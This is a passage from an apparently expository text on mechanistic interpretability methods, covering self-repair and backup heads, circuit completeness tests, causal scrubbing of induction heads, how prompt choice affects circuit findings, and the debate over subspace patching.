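Suppose the right token's score is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so a 2% rescaling hides nearly two fifths of the head's contribution.

For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda looked at the tokens where its direct effect was largest. S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of them under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Across many layers, they estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat this as a rough indication, partly because they had to cap the percentages for single tokens at 0 and 100. (Their introduction gives 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.)

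This part of self-repair is a side effect of the ablation, so some of the blame does fall on the measurement, as a fault of the A4 kind. A researcher can check this separately by holding S at its normal value during the ablation, as Rushing and Nanda suggest, and seeing how much of the self-repair disappears.

Another portion comes from erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the score falls by only 0.3, although no other component has replaced the head. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons account for much of this. For one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that repaired the most made up for at least a tenth of the head's effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. But the neurons differ between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the tokens.

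Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a similar subtraction in unablated models. In five of seven model families, a layer's output tends to point partly against the output of the layer just before it. The average cosine similarity is about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. Interventions showed that this correction depends on the strength of the previous layer's output. Ablating a layer in such a model should therefore also weaken the correction, which would look like self-repair. But this correction cannot explain the backup heads, because GPT-2 is one of the two families without the pattern.

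### Were the backup heads a Neptune?

The prediction that the model would fail without its name movers assumed that no other head would copy the name. Wang and colleagues gave up this assumption and proposed eight more heads, the backup heads, much as Adams and Leverrier proposed another planet. The comparison isn't exact, because adding these heads to the circuit also expanded the hypothesis itself. Neptune's existence was confirmed by an observation that didn't depend on the anomaly in Uranus's orbit. The equivalent here would be to see the backup heads moving names while the name movers are working.

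Rushing and Nanda found that, on a broader range of text, the "backup" heads sometimes move names in the intact model. When they gave these heads the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, the heads began to move names. The first result is stronger support because it involves no ablation, while the swap amounts to zero-ablating every attention head and MLP block in between.

So the proposal was not ad hoc, and it was right about what the heads can do. But the word "backup" is misleading if it suggests that they exist for emergencies. Rushing and Nanda speculate instead that an earlier part of the model writes a signal that a name needs moving, and that the first head able to respond moves the name and removes the signal. On this account, ablating that head leaves the signal in place, and a later head responds to it. They found some supporting evidence, in that some heads do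 less when their own output is added back to their input. But they also note that previous token heads and induction heads don't seem to undergo self-repair, so the account probably doesn't hold for every kind of head.

The dropout explanation did worse because McGrath and colleagues checked its prediction and found it false, at least if dropout was supposed to be the only cause.

### Parts that look unnecessary one at a time

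Measuring faithfulness could not have revealed the backup heads. Wang and colleagues also tried a smaller circuit with no backup or negative heads, and its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's, which was 0.46 away.

Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. They removed the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full model, then checked whether the two still performed alike. If the model has a second mechanism that the circuit lacks, removing the first will ruin the circuit but leave the model working. The 26-head circuit did well when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test. When they searched for the worst sets by adding one head at a time, they found some that left the circuit and the model 3.09 apart, compared with an original logit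 difference of 3.56. These sets mixed heads from several classes and usually had no clear interpretation. The hypothesis was therefore still incomplete, although adding the backup heads had improved it.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use logic gates to describe the general problem. Suppose two parts feed into a third. The table gives the third part's effect on the output under each of three possible relations.

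| Parts working | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| One | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising starts from a normal prompt, where both parts work, and corrupts one of them. This changes the result for AND and ADDER but not for OR, so both parts of an OR gate look unnecessary. Denoising starts from an altered prompt, where neither part works, and restores one of them. This changes the result for OR and ADDER but not for AND. Chen and colleagues therefore use both methods to search for a circuit. They classify connections found only by noising as AND, only by denoising as OR, and by both as ADDER.

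Chen and colleagues checked this classification on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small by removing either one or two connections into the same part. Removing one connection of an AND gate did about as much damage as removing two, while for ADDER gates, removing two did much more. Removing one connection of an OR gate did little damage, but that was almost guaranteed, since they had classified a connection as OR partly because noising had not found it. Comparing one removal with two is a better test. The classification also depends on how many connections each search keeps. If noising keeps far more than denoising, some ADDER connections end up in the AND group, so Chen and colleagues kept the two circuits about the same size.

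Most circuit searches use noising and favor small circuits. One branch of an OR gate is enough for faithfulness, so keeping the circuit small is a reason to drop the others.

However, the gates don't fully describe backup heads. Both inputs to an OR gate are active in the normal run, but a backup head may do very little in that run. Denoising restores a part's activation from the normal run, so if the head was inactive then, restoring it has no effect. To find such a head, a researcher has to disable the name movers and then measure the direct effects again, as Wang and colleagues did.

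### Causal scrubbing on induction heads

An induction head continues a pattern that has occurred before. Suppose a text contains the name "Dursley", which the model splits into "D", "urs" and "ley". When "urs" appears again, the induction head attends to the "ley" that followed it the first time and raises the score of "ley". In the usual account, a previous token head has copied "urs" to the position of that first "ley", and the induction head finds the position by matching the current "urs" with the copy.

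In 2022 Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety organisation, tested this account with a method of its own. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* treats a hypothesis about a mechanism as a claim about which activations a researcher can replace with values from other inputs without changing the model's behaviour. She makes all of these replacements at once and checks whether the behaviour survives. For induction heads, the test went as follows:

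1. Run the model on a text and record its loss on the next token. The loss is lower when the model gives the right token more probability.
2. Pair the text with one other text, chosen at random.
3. Run the induction heads on the other text and everything else on the real one. The loss rises, and this is the baseline.
4. Run the induction heads again, with the real text reaching them only along the routes that matter according to the hypothesis. All other routes carry the other text.
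5. Calculate how much of the rise in loss has gone away.

The result, the share recovered, comes from the same formula as faithfulness, with the loss as the measure and step 3 as the baseline.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies causal scrubbing to a two-layer model with eight attention heads per layer and no MLP blocks. Two heads in the second layer are induction heads. The normal loss was 0.160 and the baseline 0.213, so the hypotheses had to account for a difference of 0.053.

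An attention head has three inputs: the query, the key and the value. The head compares a query from the current token with keys from the tokens it could attend to, and this determines where it attends. The value is what it copies from the token it attends to. In Redwood's first version of the usual account, the query and the value depend only on the token at their own position, and the key depends only on the previous token head. The table shows the share recovered when Redwood restricted each input separately, then all three together.

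| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Add the other first-layer heads, with attention taken from the other text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Let query and key use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Run the previous token head and some other first-layer heads in full | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. Treat those other heads as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
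| 5. Add a list of exceptions for the previous token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The first amendment accounts for first-layer heads that attend partly to the current token, as many do on almost any text. These heads change the token's representation in a predictable way that the induction heads can use. The second amendment allows for matches on more than one token. If "D" and "urs" both match an earlier passage, the evidence that "ley" comes next is stronger than if only "urs" matches.

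The third amendment came from looking at attention patterns. At the word "Democratic", one first-layer head attended to every earlier "Democratic" in the text. Copying from any of these gives the same output as copying from the current token. But when Redwood took the head's attention pattern from an unrelated text, the pattern pointed at the wrong positions, and the head's output was spoiled. Running such heads in full fixed this, at the price of a vaguer hypothesis. The fourth amendment replaced the vague part with a definite claim, that for the query these heads act as if they attended only to the current token. For the key, it went back to the second amendment's treatment. The fifth dealt with places where the previous token head doesn't behave as usual, such as after "a" or "an". (The post's prose puts the key at 97% after this step, but its list of results has 94%.)

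Redwood could have blamed the 35% score on the replacement values, since it used only one other text for each example. It blamed the hypothesis instead, and the separate scores supported that choice because they showed that most of the failure came from the query. The induction heads are also in the last layer, so no later head could compensate for changes to them. The failure was not much of a surprise, since Redwood had asked some of the researchers behind the original induction-head paper to guess the score, and their guesses were roughly right.

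In every row, the product of the three separate shares is within about one and a half percentage points of the share for all three together, a pattern the post doesn't mention. For the first version, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is 0.36, and the measured share was 0.35. This would be expected if an induction head needs its query, key and value all to be right, which is close to an AND relation.

### Learning or fitting

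The rise from 35% to 91% is weak evidence for the first three amendments, because each one let more of the real text reach the induction heads, which was almost bound to raise the score. Even the hypothesis that every route matters would score 100%, though it would not explain how the heads work.

Redwood tried other sets of token positions for the second amendment and found that the last three tokens were the smallest set that captured nearly all of the improvement. The fourth amendment was riskier, because treating the first-layer heads as attending only to the current token should have sharply lowered the query's score if those heads had been doing something else the query needed. The query's score fell only from 98% to 97%. The overall drop from 91% to 86% came from the key.

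The fifth amendment looks most like fitting the hypothesis to the data. Redwood compiled the exceptions by inspecting where the previous token head didn't behave as expected, then sorted all positions into "typical" and "atypical". The researchers concede that this division is partly wrong, since the head does different things at different atypical positions, but the score still rose by three points.

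*Causal scrubbing* encourages this kind of adjustment. It recommends using the method "in the inner loop" of research, where researchers make a hypothesis more and more specific while watching the score. Machine learning researchers usually protect against overfitting of this kind by keeping back some data until the end. Redwood used validation text, which was kept out of the model's training. This guards against the model having memorised the text, but not against researchers adjusting their hypotheses to the scores they see.

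The hypotheses would probably hold on new text of the same kind, because they contain few details that could be peculiar to particular documents. Testing them on other tokens would be a harder check. Redwood scored only examples whose last token came from a list where induction tends to help, and reports in the post that the share recovered is lower over all tokens. Another check would be to train a second model of the same design from a different random start. If the last three tokens matter to how small models do induction in general, they should matter in that model too, though the list of exceptions might not apply to it.

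The most useful check would test a prediction about something other than the recovered loss. If the induction heads use several tokens to find a match, they should attend more strongly to the earlier "ley" when "D" and "urs" both match than when only "urs" does. A researcher could write pairs of texts that differ only in the token before the first "urs" and compare the attention to the earlier "ley".

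## How the choice of prompts changes what a circuit test shows

Redwood's score for the induction heads was lower over all tokens than over the tokens where induction tends to help. Every circuit score depends on its prompts in this way. The researcher assumes (A3 in the bracket example) that her prompts make the network use the proposed mechanism and that no other mechanism affects the result. If she is wrong, a correct circuit can fail the test and an incomplete one can pass.

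### A neuron with several apparent meanings

Researchers found this problem in single neurons before they found it in circuits. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a Google language model that turns each sentence into 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron and looked at the sentences that activated it most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about what songs meant. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with a date and described an event, and those from a set of novels described characters taking things out of a coat, pocket or briefcase.

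To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences: the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction (an arbitrary mixture of neurons), or ten picked at random. The annotators knew which of four datasets the sentences came from, but not whether they were top sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the random sets. Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

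Bolukbasi and colleagues blamed three things. The datasets cover different parts of English, and a simple classifier could tell which dataset a sentence came from using the 768 numbers BERT assigned it. BERT also gives similar sentences similar numbers, so the sentences furthest along a direction tend to resemble each other whatever it encodes, which would explain why random directions did as well as neurons. Finally, some annotators found nearly three times as many patterns per set as others.

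Some directions kept a consistent meaning. Within a single dataset, between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady trend, meaning the word became more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a trend in all four datasets, but this is far more than chance would produce.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. A later study of neurons, *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), took its prompts from a large mixed collection of text and checked that each neuron's top prompts came from at least two of the collection's sources.

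### Sentences on which the algorithm should fail

The indirect-object circuit is supposed to drop the repeated name and output the other. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues wrote sentences on which this algorithm should fail, in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Their DoubleIO variant mentions the indirect object twice, as in "When Mary and John went to the café, Mary was happy. John handed a drink to". Both names occur twice, so dropping repeated names leaves nothing to output. The TripleIO variant adds another sentence about Mary. If the circuit suppresses whichever name occurs most often, it should output "John" here.

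The table gives average logit differences on 200 sentences of each kind. Faithfulness here is the circuit's figure divided by the model's.

| Sentences | Algorithm's answer | Full model | Circuit alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Mary | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| DoubleIO | None | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| TripleIO | John | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

Two predictions failed on DoubleIO. If the algorithm described how GPT-2 small does the task, the model should have favoured neither name, but it favoured the right one with about 89% probability. The circuit should also have failed, but it did almost as well as on the original sentences and better than the full model. Wang and colleagues had tested the model on sentences much like DoubleIO and seen it do worse, but they had not run the circuit on them.

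Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's success to the ablation. In the circuit as Wang and colleagues specified it, the duplicate token heads and induction heads work only at the second mention of the subject, the second "John". The test replaces these heads' outputs at every other position with an average. The circuit can therefore detect that "John" is repeated but not that "Mary" is, so it suppresses "John" and outputs "Mary", the right answer. Nainani and colleagues call this S2 Hacking, after their label for the second mention of the subject.

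The attention patterns support this explanation. In the full model, one S-inhibition head splits its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary". In the isolated circuit, it gives "John" more than twice as much attention as "Mary". One duplicate token head and two induction heads also treat the two names about equally in the full model but favour "John" in the circuit. Testing on the original sentences could not have revealed the problem, because only one name in them occurs twice.

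### What the unexpected success counts against

If the circuit succeeded because connections were missing, restoring them should make it perform worse. When Nainani and colleagues restored ten connections from the second "Mary", the circuit's logit difference on DoubleIO fell from 2.72 to 1.62. On TripleIO, restoring twenty connections from the later mentions of "Mary" lowered it from 3.17 to 0.97. Restoring connections from the first "Mary" alone changed little. The explanation passed a test it could have failed, so it was not ad hoc.

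The new circuits still don't match the model exactly, with faithfulness of 77% on DoubleIO and 79% on TripleIO. On DoubleIO, the old circuit's logit difference was 0.60 too high and the new one's is 0.50 too low, so the error shrank only slightly. On TripleIO, it shrank from 1.95 to 0.25.

The two failed predictions have different causes. The circuit's success is evidence against where its boundary was drawn. Wang and colleagues had left out connections that hardly mattered in their sentences, because no other name was repeated, but those connections matter once "Mary" is repeated too. The ablation removed everything outside the circuit, as intended. The test would have misled only someone who took the circuit's right answers as evidence that the model reaches them the same way.

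The model's success counts against the algorithm because "drop the repeated name" gives no answer when both names are repeated. The model must also have some way to choose between them. Nainani and colleagues found part of this mechanism and left the rest to later work. Both the model and the new circuit do better when "Mary" comes before "John", and one previous token head attends mostly to whichever name comes first. In the full model, two of the S-inhibition heads still strongly favour the second "John", which may be why the model usually gets the answer right.

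Most of the claim about the heads survived. When Nainani and colleagues searched for the heads again on the new sentences, the same name mover and S-inhibition heads had the largest effects. They also report that the new circuits share 92% and 85% of their connections with the old one, but this overlap is weaker evidence than the repeated search, because the new circuits consist of the old one's 110 connections plus ten or twenty more.

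### How much circuits change with the prompts

Nainani and colleagues extended a circuit that others had found by hand. Automated methods score each connection (edge) on each prompt, average the scores, and keep the edges with the largest averages. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) treat the resulting circuit as an estimate from a sample and ask how much it would change with another sample.

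They compare circuits by their overlap:

overlap = edges in both circuits ÷ edges in either circuit

Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new samples from the same prompts, with replacement, and searched for a circuit on each. The average overlap between circuits was almost exactly 0.56, which is the overlap of two 100-edge circuits that share 72 of their 128 distinct edges. The average was 0.79 for newly generated datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. These averages cover three models and up to three tasks: indirect objects, subject–verb agreement, and completing a date range with a later year.

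Oddly, resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than rewording them did. Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that the general mechanism is fairly robust to rewording, while the exact edges depend on sampling noise. But they did not paraphrase the agreement prompts, so the two averages cover different sets of tasks. Some of the circuits were also tiny, with between 3 and 33 edges in one of the Llama models. Swapping one edge in a six-edge circuit lowers the overlap to 0.71.

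Some researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling is above 0.8. They acknowledge that their measure counts all edges equally, so changes at the circuit's periphery could hide a stable core.

Some of the variation in edge effects across prompts comes from the network, and some comes from the method used to search for circuits. When Méloux and colleagues measured each edge's effect exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With the faster approximation that most searches use, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

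In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) reduced the part of the variance that comes from the search. The standard method moves the input in small steps from an altered prompt to the original one. At each step it records the gradient, which is how strongly the output responds to a small change in an activation. It then multiplies the average gradient by the activation's total change. Wu and colleagues instead multiply each step's gradient by the activation's change in that step and add up the results.

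Suppose an activation rises by 0.1 while the gradient is 4, then by 0.9 while the gradient is 0. The output rises by 0.4, and the new method also gives 0.4. The standard method gives 2, because it multiplies the average gradient of 2 by the total change of 1, including the 0.9 that had no effect on the output. When Wu and colleagues changed the sample, the new method's circuits overlapped at least as much as the standard method's in four models.

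Sampling noise can also be small. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on three subsets of the indirect-object data, and the top 1% differed by only about 4% between subsets. *Certified Circuits* (2026) repeats the search on many random subsamples and keeps only the parts that provably stay in the circuit under a limited number of changes to the dataset. This guarantee doesn't cover a new type of sentence, which may differ from everything in the dataset.

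To measure how rewording a prompt affects a circuit, a researcher has to know how much the circuit varies between samples of the same data. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) makes this comparison for language models that grade text. For one model and task, the circuits found before and after rewording the instruction overlapped by 75%. Circuits from two halves of the original data overlapped by 65–70%, so the rewording did not measurably reduce the overlap. Renaming the labels of the prompt's fields as well lowered the overlap by 10 to 25 percentage points. In the worst case, it fell to about the level found between circuits for different tasks.

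Wu and colleagues found a much larger effect when they changed the sentence template. They searched for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, and the circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between them. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in endless ways.

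Results are more consistent across prompts for whole heads than for edges. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compares two styles of prompting and finds that they share an average of 73% of a task's "lexical task heads". The shared heads also produce the same outputs under both styles.

### Circuits that contain more than the task

Prompts can also engage skills other than the one being studied. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Skill Path* that real text rarely calls for only one skill. If some texts in an induction dataset also involve arithmetic, the search may add routes for arithmetic to the "induction circuit". Accuracy would not reveal the mistake, because those routes do help the model predict the next word in those texts.

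As a remedy, *Skill Path* proposes making two altered versions of each text. One is meant to require the same skills as the original except the target skill. The other tests what the model would predict from the last token alone, as when "Francis" is enough to suggest "Bacon". The method then searches for a circuit on each of the three versions and keeps the routes that appear for the original text but for neither altered one.

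In GPT-2 small, removing the routes selected in this way changed almost all of the circuit's predictions, while removing 500 random routes had much less effect. This shows that the selected routes matter for these texts. It is weaker evidence that they belong to the target skill alone, because that conclusion also requires that the altered texts removed that skill and nothing else. The subtraction also discards any route that the target skill shares with another skill. The remaining routes can't reproduce the model's output by themselves, as *Skill Path* acknowledges, so the usual faithfulness test doesn't apply to them.

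### Narrowing the claim or proposing another mechanism

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that a circuit for subject–verb agreement failed on one type of new prompt. Sufficiency, which measures how far intervening on the circuit alone controls the verb, was 83% on the original template and between 81% and 88% on most altered versions. It was lower when an adverb was added before the verb.

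One could keep the circuit claim by restricting it to sentences without such an adverb. The restricted claim fits all the results, but it predicts less than the original, so it fails Popper's test for such changes.

Narrowing a claim to certain prompts can still be honest. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that an ablation supports a claim only about the prompts on which researchers ran it, and that extending the claim to other prompts requires further assumptions. If so, the broad claim went beyond its evidence from the start. But the researcher should then define the limit by features of the prompts themselves, so that others can tell in advance which new prompts the claim covers.

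Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. Under this definition, the assumption that the prompts engage the circuit could never be false, since any prompt that didn't engage it would belong to another task. The definition would become informative if researchers could predict which circuit a sentence will engage, but Wu and colleagues say there is no principled way to do this yet.

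The other option is to claim that the adverb triggers a different mechanism. If so, ablating the original circuit should do little damage to performance on sentences with an adverb, and a search on those sentences should find a circuit that works there but not on the original ones. If the ablation ruins performance on both kinds of sentence, the adverb sentences still depend on the original circuit, and the prediction more likely failed because the circuit's boundary was drawn in the wrong place.

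Low overlap between two circuits is not enough to show that they are different mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a task that requires copying a token from earlier in the prompt. The prompts differed only in how common their tokens were. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that the circuits had different edges, but that edges found only with rare tokens, say, also helped with common ones. In the four larger models, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. (Even searches on unchanged data can return different circuits that work equally well.)

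The same method can detect a second mechanism when there is one. As a control, the researchers trained small transformers either to copy a token from the prompt or to ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer, depending on a cue. In six models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts of the network. In these models, the circuits found under the two cues differed in what they did as well as in their edges. This makes the negative result on copying more convincing, although the test could have missed differences in accuracy smaller than about one to three percentage points.

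High overlap between circuits doesn't prove that they use the same mechanism, either. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces why each head attends to a particular token on a single prompt. The method splits the head's input into contributions from earlier parts of the network, then removes the most influential ones until the head stops attending to that token. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into groups according to the order of the names, the same difference that separated the ABBA and BABA scores. Heads received systematically different signals in different groups. In Pythia-160M, the groups followed smaller changes in wording.

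Franco and colleagues conclude that the model has distinct ways of identifying the indirect object. If so, the heads do not always follow one algorithm, though it could still be true that certain heads do the task. This evidence is more direct than an overlap figure because it concerns the signals the heads receive. They report that removing these signals often affects the model's performance on the task.

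A low score on a single prompt is weak evidence that the model uses another mechanism there. Wu and colleagues found extreme scores even when they searched for a separate circuit on every prompt, usually where the full model barely preferred the right answer. Scores on such prompts are extreme partly because calculating them involves dividing by a small number, as with the indirect-object scores, and partly because the minor edges left out of the circuit account for a larger share of the total effect.

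It is harder to tell whether GPT-2 small uses different mechanisms for the two groups of agreement templates. Wu and colleagues have some evidence that it does, beyond the overlap between circuits. For example, when they patched a circuit found on one sentence to encourage plural verbs in another, the model favoured singular verbs instead. But *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* reports that activations from one template usually control agreement in another, although those from the simplest template don't transfer to the rest. A more decisive test would be to run each group's circuit on the other group's sentences. If GPT-2 small has two mechanisms for agreement, each circuit should work well only on the templates used to find it.

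## The dispute over subspace patching, where a passed test was blamed on the method

A circuit can pass a test for the wrong reason, as the indirect-object circuit did on sentences that repeat both names. Since 2023 researchers have argued over another possible case of this, which involves subspace patching, a form of activation patching that overwrites only part of an activation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that such a patch can produce the predicted behaviour through a pathway the model normally leaves unused. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, answer that the effect is an ordinary fact about how networks represent information. (This is Zhengxuan Wu, not the Wu who studied the agreement prompts.)

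### Patching along one direction

To test whether a model stores a feature along a particular direction, a researcher changes how far the activation extends along that direction and leaves the rest alone:

patched activation on B = activation on B + (*p*A − *p*B) × *v*

Here *v* is the direction, a vector scaled to length 1, and *p*A and *p*B are how far the activations on prompts A and B extend along it.

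Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions by gradient descent. It looks for the direction along which patching best makes the model behave as if a chosen variable had changed. If the search succeeds, the researcher may conclude that the model stores the variable along that direction. This conclusion depends on the auxiliary assumption that the patch works through the mechanism the model uses on ordinary prompts.

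A network with three hidden units shows how the assumption can fail. On input *x*, the units are *h*1 = *x*, *h*2 = 0 and *h*3 = *x*, and the output is *h*2 + *h*3, so the network copies its input through *h*3. Suppose the activation from input 3 is patched into input 1 along (1, 1, 0)/√2, a direction that mixes *h*1 and *h*2. The activations for inputs 3 and 1 have components 3/√2 and 1/√2 along this direction, a difference of √2. The patch therefore adds √2 times the direction, or (1, 1, 0), which raises both *h*1 and *h*2 by 1.

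| Patch from input 3 into input 1 | *h*1, *h*2, *h*3 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| *h*3 | 1, 0, 3 | 3 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 2, 1, 1 | 2 |
| *h*1 and *h*2, both in full | 3, 0, 1 | 1 |

The output moves from 1 to 2, although *h*1 never reaches the output and *h*2 is 0 on every input. Makelov and colleagues call *h*1 causally disconnected and *h*2 dormant. The patch takes the difference between the inputs' *h*1 values and writes part of it into *h*2, where it affects the output. In their own version *h*2 has twice the weight, so the output becomes 3, as it would if the researcher had patched *h*3.

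### The experiments on GPT-2

An MLP block in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 hidden numbers and compresses them to 768 before adding them to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation therefore cannot affect anything later. These dimensions form the null space of the block's output weights, and the remaining dimensions form the row space.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the signal that carries the order of the two names to the name movers. They used DAS to find one direction in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream just after that layer. Both places lie between the S-inhibition heads, which write the signal, and the name movers, which read it. But Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this MLP.

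Each patch came from a sentence with the two names in the opposite order, so a successful patch should make the model output the wrong name. The main score is the average share of the logit difference that the patch removes. At 100% the two names have equal logits on average, and above 100% the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

| Patch | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
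| MLP, direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, row-space part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP, null-space part of that direction | 0% | 0% |
| MLP, whole activation | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream, direction found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, row-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream, whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The diagnostic that Makelov and colleagues propose is the comparison between the first two rows. Split the direction into its null-space part, which cannot affect the output, and the rest. If the model really uses the direction, patching along the rest alone should work about as well. In the MLP block, the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%, and patching the whole activation slightly helped the right answer. The residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect. (No part of the residual stream is disconnected from every later component,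 so for this comparison they counted only what the name movers' queries can read.)

They tested on names, places and sentence templates that were not used in the search, so the MLP result isn't simply overfitting. It also doesn't depend on using a single direction. With 100 directions, the patch removed 62% of the logit difference and flipped 13% of the answers.

Makelov and colleagues also ran DAS on an MLP block with random weights and added the resulting change to the real block's output. This patch reduced the logit difference even more than the original one. A random block has learned nothing about names, but it still receives the name-order signal from the residual stream and can write to that stream. They therefore expect misleading directions in any MLP block that sits between two parts of a circuit that communicate through the residual stream.

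They also found such directions for facts. In GPT-2 XL, patching along one direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when they removed the null-space part. This may explain an older puzzle about why ROME, a method that changes a fact by making a small edit to one MLP block's weights, works even on blocks where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. In the middle layers, Makelov and colleagues could closely imitate ROME's edits by intervening along one direction, and the imitation depended almost entirely on the null-space part. ROME can still be a good editing tool, since an edit is allowed to create a new pathway, but a successful edit is poor evidence of where the fact was stored.

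### The reply

Wu and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, accept that the effect exists and will be common in MLP blocks, but they reject the word "illusion". The activations that real inputs produce occupy only part of the space, and that part need not line up with the directions that affect the next layer. A genuine representation distributed over many neurons will therefore usually have a component in the null space. They argue that calling a direction illusory because it has such a component would make good explanations illusory too.

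Their example is the three-unit network with *h*2 counted double. Everyone accepts *h*3 as the unit that carries the signal. But when they split the *h*3 direction into its two parts and patched along the row-space part alone, only 20% of the effect remained, so the direction failed a diagnostic it should have passed.

They also deny that *h*1 and *h*2 are the only proper units for describing the network. In the version without the doubling, *h*2 is the sum of (*h*1 + *h*2)/2 and (*h*2 − *h*1)/2. On input 1 these are ½ and −½, which cancel. The patch raises the first to 1½ and leaves the second unchanged, so they no longer cancel. Described this way, the network copies its input by two routes but normally cancels one out, and the patch has revealed the cancelled route. Linear algebra gives no reason to prefer the original units. Makelov and colleagues had conceded this about their toy network,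 where they call the distinction between dormant and faithful directions artificial.

The reply's other objections concern the experiments. Wu and colleagues say that a direction that flips 4% of answers is a failure to find any relevant structure. They had seen about 85% in their own study of the model Alpaca. The share of the logit difference removed can also be large when the output barely changes. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the share is about 50%, but the answer is the same. The factual experiments trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on that pair. This rewards a direction for making the model repeat the other prompt's answer, which is little evidence of how the model recalls facts, and there is no reason to expect the direction to generalise.

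### What the two sides disagree about

Both sides accept the measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the name-order search and flipped 70% of answers by patching the residual stream and 4% by patching the MLP block. Both sides also think that DAS can find variables the model uses.

They disagree about whether the MLP test was passed. The 4% figure is weaker evidence of failure than it looks, because Wu and colleagues also got 0% for every attention head in layer 8 alone, including the two whose omission from a group matters most. A head that scores 0% alone may still contribute part of the signal, so 4% doesn't show that the MLP direction has no effect. Makelov and colleagues had defended their score on these grounds, since several small contributions can together change the answer.

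The 20% in the reply's counterexample comes from patching with a row-space part shorter than length 1. The patching formula requires length 1, and when the part is rescaled to that length, *h*3 keeps its full effect. (A footnote in the reply wrongly says that rescaling would make things worse for *h*3.) More generally, if *v* is the direction in which two activations differ, its rescaled row-space part changes the next layer in the same way as *v* does, so a null-space component does no harm to such a direction, however large it is.

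But the misleading direction also passes the corrected diagnostic in the toy network. The network has only one output, so the row space has one dimension and both directions have the same row-space part. The diagnostic can only distinguish directions where the next layer reads many dimensions, as in GPT-2.

The dispute is really about the remaining auxiliary assumption, the choice of units. Makelov and colleagues assume that heads and MLP blocks are meaningful boundaries, and that a direction inside a block matters only if it helps explain what the block does on ordinary prompts. Wu and colleagues treat any direction that changes behaviour when patched as part of the network's causal structure. Makelov and colleagues admit that they have no definition of a true mechanistic explanation and that two signals in the MLP block could in principle cancel out. But they think strong signals are unlikely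 to cancel almost exactly in block after block, when most blocks seem to play no significant role in any given task.

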